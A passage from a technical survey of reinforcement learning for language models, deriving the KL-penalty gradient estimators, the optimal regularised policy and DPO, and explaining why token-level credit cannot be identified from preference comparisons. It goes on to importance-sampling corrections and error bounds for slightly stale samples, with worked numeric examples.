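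The number of bits in each reward doesn't explain most of the noise either. In the 1,000-token version of the earlier example, suppose a learner knows that the reward depends on whether one token is A or B, but not which token or which letter. There are 2,000 possibilities, and each sample rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 samples would almost certainly leave only the right one. The learner could then update only that token's logit. A shared advantage averaged over the same 20 samples gives the first logit the correct update, but it also adds noise to the other 999 logits, with a combined size about seven times that of the correct update.

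## Proofs about judgements of whole responses

In training on human preferences, the reward usually combines the reward model's single score for the whole response with a KL penalty that compares the model with its frozen reference copy at every token. The penalty makes the problem easier to analyse because it gives the best policy an exact formula. This formula also assigns a separate credit to each token, but we can't confirm from human comparisons alone that this credit is correct.

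### A score at the end and a penalty at every token

PPO expects a reward at every step, so the software has to attach the response's score to some token. Open-source implementations attach it to the last one, as *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) notes. With the penalty included, the reward for token $t$ in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) is

$$r_t = R(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[y_t = \text{end}] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

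Here $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the end token and 0 elsewhere, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes this layout as a sparse reward on the last token combined with a dense penalty on every token.

Take the answer "Probably not." again, with a score of 2 and $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the reference model gave "Probably" a probability of 0.25 rather than 0.5 and agreed with the policy about everything else. The first token then earns −0.1 × ln 2 = −0.07, the next two earn 0, and the end token earns 2. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference does earns a small bonus instead. But the average penalty at any prefix is a KL divergence, which is never negative:

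$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

These per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole responses. The log-ratio of two response probabilities is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, and for a fixed prefix the average log-ratio of the next token is, by definition, the divergence at that prefix. Therefore

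$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The policy generates the prefixes, so a disagreement at a prefix it never generates adds no penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show that the whole-response and token-level objectives are the same without discounting.

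*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* concludes that the penalty lowers the reward for longer responses, and adds a length bonus in training to compensate. This concern is reasonable when the policy differs from the reference throughout the response, but length alone doesn't increase the penalty. If the policy matches the reference exactly after the tenth token, the next thousand tokens add nothing to the penalty.

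### Three ways to apply the penalty

PPO includes each token's penalty in that token's reward. As Lambert explains, the value network then predicts the return with the penalties subtracted, and a token's advantage is affected only by the penalties on that token and later ones.

In leave-one-out REINFORCE, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, instead sum the penalties and subtract them from the response's score:

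$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Every token then gets the same advantage, computed from $\tilde R$. If PPO uses full returns, the two conventions have the same average gradient, because penalties before a token contribute zero on average to that token's gradient term, as do any earlier rewards. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that leaving out these penalties removes almost half the terms in the KL part of the gradient estimate.

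GRPO usually leaves the penalty out of the reward and adds a separate term to the loss. Write $u_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$. The two common estimates of the divergence at a prefix are

$$k_1 = -\log u_t, \qquad k_3 = u_t - 1 - \log u_t.$$

Both have the right average, because $u_t$ averages to 1 over tokens sampled from the policy. GRPO uses $k_3$, which is never negative and is usually less noisy.

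Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that subtracting the penalty from the reward, as the leave-one-out method does, changes GRPO's objective, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties, and the division cancels $\beta$, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. They instead compute the GRPO advantage from the correctness scores alone, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of log-ratios from the current token onwards.

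### When the loss version has the wrong gradient

The parameters affect an average in two ways. They change the quantity being averaged, and they change how often each sample occurs. For an estimate $\hat K$ of the divergence, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat K] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \hat K\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

When $\hat K$ is part of the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term. Tang and Munos work out the consequences. For $k_1$, the first term is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, which is zero. The penalty then adds noise and has no other average effect, whatever the value of $\beta$. For $k_3$, the gradient at a fixed prefix averages to

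$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-u_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\big] = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(v \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

This is the gradient of a KL divergence with the two models swapped. It still pulls the policy towards the reference, but with a different strength. Suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and one logit controls the policy's choice between them. The gradients with respect to that logit are as follows.

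| Policy's probability of A | Intended KL gradient | Gradient of $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The two gradients agree near the reference, but at 0.99 the $k_3$ gradient is about eleven times as large as the intended one. In other cases it is smaller. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.01 and the policy has raised it to 0.5, the intended gradient is 1.15 and the $k_3$ gradient is 0.49. So the $k_3$ loss pushes back strongly when the policy abandons tokens that are likely under the reference, and less strongly when it adopts tokens that are unlikely under the reference. Tang and Munos call the regularising effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term $u_t - 1$, which was meant to reduce noise.

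A loss made of per-token penalties has another flaw, even if each penalty has the right gradient at its own prefix. Each token also affects which prefixes come next. Suppose the policy and the reference both start with A or B at 0.5 each. After A, the policy always writes C, while the reference does so half the time. After B, the two models agree. Starting with A therefore costs ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty should make A less likely, with a gradient of 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.17 on the first logit. A per-token loss gives 0, since the models agree about the first token. The full gradient charges each token for the later log-ratios too:

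$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) fixes the first flaw by multiplying $k_3$ by the importance ratio between the current policy and the one that produced the samples. On fresh samples this ratio equals 1, but its gradient isn't zero and supplies the missing term at each token. The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ changes from $1-u_t$ to $-\log u_t$. For a sampled token with probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.005 under the policy, the factor changes from −99 to −4.6. The correction works one token at a time, so it leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

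These errors matter little while the policy stays close to the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with $\beta = 0.001$, the $k_3$ loss and a correct gradient gave similar results. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. Training with the $k_3$ loss made little progress, and gradients that included later tokens worked better than the best per-token version.

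In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward, the only one of the four options with an unbiased gradient. Some runs were unstable with $k_1$ in the loss. With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every penalty strength. Training was stable with $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO, but scores were lower than with $k_1$ in the reward. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward scored on average 6% higher, in relative terms, than $k_3$ in the loss on maths tests and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the differences were 16% and 4%.

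Bias may not explain all of this gap. Shah and colleagues compared the two methods at equal $\beta$, but the same $\beta$ can act as a much stronger penalty with $k_3$ in the loss, and their runs with weaker penalties generally scored better. Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty, which makes the choice between the two methods less important for these models.

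### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective for one prompt is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[R(x,y) - \beta\big(\log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

To find its maximum, multiply each response's reference probability by its exponentiated score and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

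Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. One extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

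Putting $k_3$ in the loss changes which policy is optimal. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - R)$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two one-token responses start out equally likely and score 10 and 0, with $\beta = 1$. The intended policy gives the worse one a probability of 0.005%, but the $k_3$ optimum gives it about 5%.

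The best policy also has a token-by-token form. Let $M(s)$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over everything the reference model might write after prefix $s$. Adding up $\pi^*$ over all the responses that begin with $s$ gives the reference probability of $s$ times $M(s)/Z(x)$. Dividing this quantity for the prefix with token $v$ added by the same quantity for the prefix alone gives

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,\frac{M(s,v)}{M(s)}.$$

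Each token's reference probability is therefore multiplied by the average exponentiated score of its continuations, relative to the average over all possible next tokens.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model generates two tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is C or D, each with probability 0.5. The response AC scores ln 5, or 1.61, and the other three score 0. After A, the average exponentiated score is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. After B it is 1, and over all responses it is 2. The best policy therefore starts with A with probability 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. After A, it generates C with probability 0.5 × 5/3 = 0.83, so it produces AC 62.5% of the time, up from 25% under the reference model. The whole-response formula gives the same probability, 0.25 × 5/2 = 0.625.

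The value of a prefix under the best policy is $V(s) = \beta\log M(s)$, which is the expected future score minus the expected future penalties. After A it is ln 3, or 1.10, whereas the reference model's average score there is 0.80. The value is higher because the best policy goes on to favour C.

Rare high scores can dominate this average, even when they are wrong. If a reward model mistakenly gives 10 to one continuation in 100 and 0 to the rest, the average score after that prefix is only 0.1. But at $\beta = 1$, $M(s)$ is about 221, so the best policy makes the prefix about 221 times as likely as an originally equally likely alternative whose continuations all score 0. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves towards such errors, but even the exact optimum moves towards them.

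Computing $M(s)$ exactly would require every possible continuation, so training has to approximate it. Brown and colleagues built a method on the relation

$$Q(s,v) = V(s) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)},$$

where $Q(s,v)$ is the value of writing $v$ after $s$ and then following the best policy. Their network predicts $Q$ as the sum of a learned prefix value and the policy's own log-ratio, so correcting the prediction also updates the policy. They prove that the updates match those of a modified version of PPO. On 1-billion-parameter models, the method optimised the penalised reward about as well as PPO, and a language-model judge preferred its outputs more often.

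### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for $\pi^*$ can also be used in reverse, to find the scores for which a given policy would be best:

$$R(x,y) = \beta\big(\log\pi^*(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), substitutes the expression into the Bradley-Terry model. That model depends only on the difference between two scores, so the unknown $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Splitting the response probabilities into tokens then gives the loss

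$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid s^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t \mid s^+_t)} - \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid s^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t \mid s^-_t)}\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. One human judgement has become a sum of token terms.

If the current policy gives the annotator's choice a probability of $P$, the DPO gradient gives every token in the preferred response a weight of $\beta(1-P)$ and every token in the rejected response a weight of $-\beta(1-P)$. DPO therefore has its own kind of shared advantage. But if both responses begin with the same tokens, their gradient terms cancel exactly over that opening, so the update starts at the first token where the responses differ. After that point, even identical sentences no longer cancel exactly, because their prefixes differ.

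The fitted log-ratios can still vary between tokens. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues read them as token-level advantages. The relation between $Q$ and $V$ above justifies this, since rearranging it gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)} = Q(s,v) - V(s).$$

In the two-token example, the response AD has log-ratios of +0.41 for A and −1.10 for D. A's is positive because starting with A allowed C, and D's is negative because D was written instead of C. A response that starts with B has log-ratios of −0.69 for B and 0 for whatever follows. Both responses scored 0, but the negative log-ratio is on the second token in AD and on the first token in the response that starts with B.

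Ahmadian and colleagues describe the per-token KL terms in PPO's reward as not meaningful, which seems to conflict with this, but both views can be right. During training, the log-ratio measures how far the policy has moved and contains no information about quality beyond what the policy has already learned. At the optimum, the policy has moved exactly as far as each token's advantage justifies.

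Reading log-ratios as advantages also does not by itself show that a large log-ratio marks a word that mattered to the annotator. Any policy that gives every token a nonzero probability is the best policy for some reward, namely the one that its own log-ratios define. Even a badly trained DPO model therefore has log-ratios that are valid advantages, but for a reward that may not match people's preferences.

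### What comparisons leave open

Suppose each token really does have a reward $r(s,v)$, and people judge a response by the sum. The probability that they prefer $y^+$ is then

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^+_t, y^+_t) - \sum_t r(s^-_t, y^-_t)\Big).$$

The probability of each comparison depends only on the responses' total rewards. If two sets of token rewards have matching totals for every response, they give every comparison the same probability, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Adding the same constant to all the totals for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities either.

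The table shows three ways to divide the scores in the two-token example. Each entry gives the first token's reward, then the second's.

| Response | Score | All on the last token | Log-ratios of the best policy | Arbitrary division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.61 | 0, then 1.61 | 0.41, then 0.51 | 100, then −98.39 |
| AD | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0.41, then −1.10 | 100, then −100 |
| BC or BD | 0 | 0, then 0 | −0.69, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

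Each total in the log-ratio column is lower than the corresponding score by 0.69, the prompt constant $\log Z(x)$. All three divisions predict that people prefer AC to AD 83% of the time, but the first gives A no credit, the second gives it moderate credit, and the third gives it a very large amount.

It is possible to describe every such alternative. Take two sets of token rewards, $r$ and $r'$, with equal totals for every finished response. For each prefix $s$, let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of $r' - r$ over the tokens written so far. Only one path leads to each prefix, so this number is well defined, and

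$$r'(s,v) = r(s,v) + \Phi(s,v) - \Phi(s).$$

$\Phi$ is zero before the first token. It is also zero for every finished response, because the totals agree. We can choose its value freely for each unfinished response in between.

DPO does arrive at a single division, but the softmax determines it, not the annotators' comparisons. The softmax makes token probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model must equal 1 at every prefix. Applied backwards from the end of the response, this condition determines every value of $\Phi$, up to the prompt constant. Other methods that build token rewards from preferences also need an assumption beyond the comparisons to settle on a division. Annotators could supply the missing information by marking words or steps, but not by comparing more pairs of finished responses.

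### Moving reward between tokens

Adding $\Phi(s,v) - \Phi(s)$ to a reward is known as potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged, a result that *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) applies to reasoning steps. For text, the proof takes one line. The added terms cancel in sequence, so the total changes by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(\text{finished response}) - \Phi(x).$$

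If $\Phi$ has the same value for every finished response, all the totals for a prompt shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, with or without a KL penalty.

The condition on finished responses is easy to miss. Let $\Phi$ be the number of tokens written so far, so that each token earns an extra point. If we subtract all these points at the last token, the best policy doesn't change. If we don't, the points are a bonus for length. We must also subtract them when a length cap cuts the response off, or training will favour responses that run into the cap.

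Any division of the reward that keeps the totals the same is shaping, by the argument above. Changing the totals can alter the best policy, as Jia and colleagues showed for step rewards equal to the expected final score.

Shaping doesn't change exact advantages either. It lowers the value of a prefix and the value of each possible next token by the same $\Phi(s)$, so their difference stays the same. What it can change is the noise when training uses sampled rewards. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the reward from token $t$ onwards becomes

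$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} r'_k = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is the original reward-to-go minus a number that depends only on the prefix, so that number acts as a baseline. Depending on the choice of $\Phi$, this can reduce the noise or increase it. In the arbitrary division above, $\Phi$ is 100 after A, so without a further baseline the second token's gradient would be multiplied by about −100 in every response that starts with A.

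The most useful choice is $\Phi(s) = V(s)$, apart from the constant for the prompt. Each token's reward is then its advantage, as in the log-ratio column of the table, and a learner can find the best policy at every prefix from the next token's reward alone. If the whole score is on the last token, the learner has to consider every continuation. But dividing the score into advantages requires knowing the value of every prefix, and finding those values is the credit-assignment problem.

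## Proofs for samples drawn from a different version of the model

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current model, but large training runs mostly use responses from a slightly older version. Weighting each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one corrects for this exactly, but for long responses this ratio varies so much that training methods use approximations instead.

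### Why the samples are slightly old

Generation is slow, and a batch isn't finished until its longest response is complete, so developers generate a large batch and make several updates from it. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, split each batch of 512 into 16 mini-batches and update the model after each one. Only the first mini-batch is on-policy, and the model has already changed 15 times when it trains on the last one.

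Many systems also generate on some machines while they train on others, so the weights used for generation lag further behind. One response can then contain tokens from several versions of the model, as Alibaba's Qwen team points out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Even with identical weights, the probabilities can differ slightly because generation and training usually run on different software.

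### The exact correction

Write $\mu$ for the older policy that produced the samples and $\pi$ for the current one. If $\pi$ is twice as likely as $\mu$ to write some response, that response turns up half as often in the samples as it should, so it has to count double. In general, each response gets a weight of $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. By the chain rule, this weight is the product of the tokens' importance ratios:

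$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)R(y)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The gradient of $\prod_t\rho_t$ is the same product times $\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, so every token's gradient is weighted by the full product. The identity requires $\mu$ to give a nonzero probability to anything $\pi$ might write, which the softmax guarantees. If several versions of the model wrote parts of one response, each token's ratio uses the version that wrote it. Siboni (2026) notes in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* that text inserted by a tool drops out of both the ratio and the gradient.

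The difficulty is that the product can be very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the response's weight is $1.001^{1000}$, or 2.72. If each has a ratio of 1.01, the weight is about 21,000. Few responses have ratios that are all above 1 or all below 1, because the ratios average to 1 at every prefix. With 500 ratios of 1.01 and 500 of 0.99, the product is 0.95. But the ratios only partly cancel. The logarithm of the product behaves like a random walk, and moderate differences in the logarithm between responses become very large differences in weight.

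### The token-level objective as an approximation

Zheng and colleagues derive the usual training objective by assuming that every ratio is close to 1. Write $\rho_t = 1 + \delta_t$ and expand the product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j + \dots \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

The approximation keeps the first-order terms and drops every product of two or more $\delta$s. Since $\nabla_\theta\delta_t = \rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, the gradient becomes

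$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the on-policy update with one extra factor per token. PPO and GRPO use the same ratio and add clipping, which limits how much the ratio can raise the objective.

In the first case above, the approximate weight is 1 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 2 instead of 2.72, which is tolerable. In the second, it is 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11 instead of 21,000, which is useless. The gradient is less accurate than the objective in both cases. In the first, the exact gradient multiplies every token's term by 2.72, but the token-level gradient multiplies it by only 1.001. The objective is accurate to first order, but the gradient omits the first-order terms from all the other tokens, so it is exact only when the two policies are equal.

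A badly wrong weight on one response need not mean a badly wrong average. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact expression for what the approximate objective leaves out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j-1\Big)\Big].$$

Each term multiplies the change at one token by the change in everything after it. These terms matter when the changes are large and the score depends on how tokens combine.

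Suppose every token is A or B, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 under the older policy to 0.6 under the current one. If the score is the fraction of tokens that are A, the expected score rises by 0.1, and the approximation gives exactly that increase for responses of any length. If a ten-token response scores 1 only when every token is A, and 0 otherwise, the expected score becomes 6.2 times as high, but the approximation gives only 3 times. A maths solution is closer to the second case, because one wrong step can spoil the answer.

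### One token, the prefix or the whole response

The token-level gradient uses only each token's own ratio, which corrects for how likely the current policy is to write the token after its prefix, but not for how likely it is to reach that prefix. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives a two-token example in which both policies always write the same second token after a certain first token, so the second token's ratio is exactly 1. If the older policy chose that first token half the time and the current policy chooses it once in 1,000, the pair appears 500 times as often in the older policy's samples as in the current policy's, but the second token's ratio leaves its weight unchanged. The paper proves that this mismatch has no upper limit.

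An intermediate choice is the prefix ratio, which multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token:

$$\rho_{1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k.$$

In the example, this product gives the second token a weight of 0.002. Siboni shows that for text, the product exactly equals the current policy's probability of reaching the prefix and writing the token, divided by the same probability under the policy that produced the sample. This holds because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. A robot arm can reach one position by many paths, so there the product would be right only on average.

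The drawback of a longer product is its higher variance. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance $\chi^2$, the product of $n$ of them has variance $(1+\chi^2)^n - 1$. The table applies this formula to the 100th token of a 1,000-token response.

| Weight on the 100th token | Variance if ratios typically differ from 1 by 1% | Variance if they typically differ by 10% |
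|---|---|---|
| Its own ratio | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Prefix ratio | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| Full product | 0.11 | about 21,000 |

With differences of 1%, even the full product is usable at this length, but with differences of 10%, a few responses would dominate any realistic batch. Assuming independence is a simplification, but the predicted growth seems about right. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the prefix ratio grew roughly with the square root of the token's position.

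Siboni suggests a compromise between the one-token ratio and the full prefix ratio, which raises the ratio of the tokens before the current one to a power $\alpha$ between 0 (the one-token ratio) and 1 (the full prefix ratio). Siboni could compute everything exactly for six-token responses from a four-token vocabulary. When the two policies were quite different, the one-token gradient was poorly aligned with the true gradient, with a cosine of 0.20. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the cosine was 0.53, and the estimate of how much the policy had improved had a mean squared error 32% lower than with the one-token ratio. The full prefix ratio had no bias, but its mean squared error was about ten times that of the one-token ratio.

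Siboni also tested when the correction helps, using a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters that filled in short structured records. When the correct ending depended on how the record began, $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the average score early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO, and all 16 paired runs improved. When the score depended only on the ending, the gain was 1.9 points and only half the runs improved. These results fit the analysis of the neglected terms, though the task is much shorter and simpler than ordinary reasoning.

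### Is the prefix ratio unbiased?

Zhang and colleagues claim that the prefix ratio gives an unbiased gradient with less variance than the full product. Given the prefix, the ratio of the remaining tokens averages to 1, so they argue that leaving it out removes noise and nothing else. Their proposition is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{1:t}\,A_t(s_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

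This is correct if $A_t$ is the token's true advantage under the current policy. That advantage depends only on the prefix and the token, so it doesn't matter which version of the model generated the rest of the response. Lei and colleagues prove the same result and state explicitly that the advantage is that of the current policy.

But neither group has those advantages in training. Both compute one advantage from the final score and apply it to every token. That score depends on the ending, which the older policy wrote. Let $Q^\mu(s_t,y_t)$ be the expected score when $\mu$ finishes the response, and $Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)$ the expected score when $\pi$ does. For a given prefix and token,

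$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\rho_{1:t}\,R \mid s_t,y_t\big] = \rho_{1:t}\,Q^{\mu}(s_t,y_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\rho_{1:t}\Big(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)R \,\Big|\, s_t,y_t\Big] = \rho_{1:t}\,Q^{\pi}(s_t,y_t).$$

The gradient needs $Q^\pi$, the current policy's expected score. The ending's ratio averages to 1 by itself, but it can't be replaced by 1 when it multiplies a score that depends on the ending. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point by using the ending's ratio to turn a stored response into an estimate of $Q^\pi$.

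This bias can reverse an update. Suppose a response starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both the old and current policies. Responses that start with B always score 0.5. Those that start with A score 1 if the next token is C and 0 otherwise, and training has raised the probability of C after A from 0.2 to 0.8. Starting with A now scores 0.8 on average, so the true gradient on A's logit is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +0.075. But the old samples that start with A average only 0.2, and the first token's prefix ratio is 1, so the estimated gradient is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.075. Using the full product of ratios gives the correct gradient, because responses that start with A and continue with C get a weight of 4, which raises the average for A to 0.8.

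A change from 0.2 to 0.8 is far larger than one would expect within a batch, and the bias shrinks as the two policies' endings become more alike. But the bias affects early tokens most, since they have the longest endings. The prefix ratio also corrects early tokens least, because for the first token it equals the one-token ratio. A value network that accurately predicted the current policy's scores would satisfy the assumption, but Zheng and colleagues avoid value networks because they found reliable ones very hard to build.

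Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, have an identity that needs no ratio for the ending and uses the older policy's advantage $A^\mu$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{1:t}\,A^{\mu}(s_t,y_t)\Big].$$

This formula gives the total improvement, not the gradient at one token, so there is no contradiction. Each prefix ratio contains the probabilities of all the earlier tokens, so differentiating the formula gives token $k$ the sum of $\rho_{1:t}A^\mu(s_t,y_t)$ over every $t \ge k$. The later terms account for how the current policy's endings have changed. In the example, A's own advantage is −0.15 and the later term adds 0.6 on average, so A's total is +0.45. B's total is +0.15, so the difference is 0.3, as it should be.

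The training objective in *EPIC* lets the gradient pass only through the current token's probability and gives every token the same score, so this guarantee doesn't cover its updates. Differentiating the whole prefix ratio with a shared score wouldn't work either, because on fresh samples the first token of a 1,000-token response would appear in 1,000 prefix ratios and the last token in only one, giving the first token 1,000 times the weight of the last.

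### How the error bounds grow with length

Li, Liu and colleagues study how far the improvement that the token-level objective predicts for an update can be from the true improvement, when scores lie between 0 and 1. Here $\delta$ now stands for the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities at any prefix. The classical bound on the error is $T(T-1)\delta$, which grows with the square of the response length. They prove tighter bounds and work through an example with $T = 4{,}096$ and $\delta = 0.0001$.

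| Bound on the error | Growth with length | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| $\tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\,\delta$ | $T^{3/2}$ | 35 |
| $2T\sqrt{\delta D}$ | $T$ if $D$ stays fixed | 8.2 |
| $4T\varepsilon V$ | $T$ if $V$ stays fixed | 4.1 |

Here $D$ is the KL divergence between whole responses, set to 0.01. The last bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Its largest value for a single token is $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and its value for whole responses is $V = 0.05$.

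The bound has fallen by a factor of about 400, but at 4.1 it still guarantees nothing. If scores are between 0 and 1, a total variation distance of 0.05 already limits the change in expected score to 0.05. At the same divergences, the third bound is below 1 only for responses under about 1,000 tokens. Its growth is linear in the response length only if longer responses add no divergence. If every token diverges by $\delta$, then $D = T\delta$ and the third bound also grows with $T^{3/2}$.

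A guarantee for long responses therefore requires the two policies to be much closer together. If responses grow from 500 tokens to 23,000, $\delta$ must fall by a factor of about 310 to keep the $T^{3/2}$ bound unchanged. These are worst-case bounds, and the usual error may be much smaller. They are a reason to make fewer or smaller updates per batch as responses get longer, but they don't show that training will fail otherwise.

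Li, Liu and colleagues propose dropping a whole response from the update if the policies diverge by more than a threshold at any of its tokens. Longer responses are more likely to be dropped. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, training keeps 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens but 10% of those with 23,000. The dropped responses may include correct answers to hard problems. They also propose variants that reduce this bias by averaging the ratio changes over the response.

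Dropping responses doesn't restore the guarantee either, as the paper acknowledges. The bounds apply only if the policies are close at every prefix the model could reach, in which case there is nothing to drop. The practical reason to use the method is that it removes responses with extreme ratios, which add the most noise.

### When re-encoding changes the tokens

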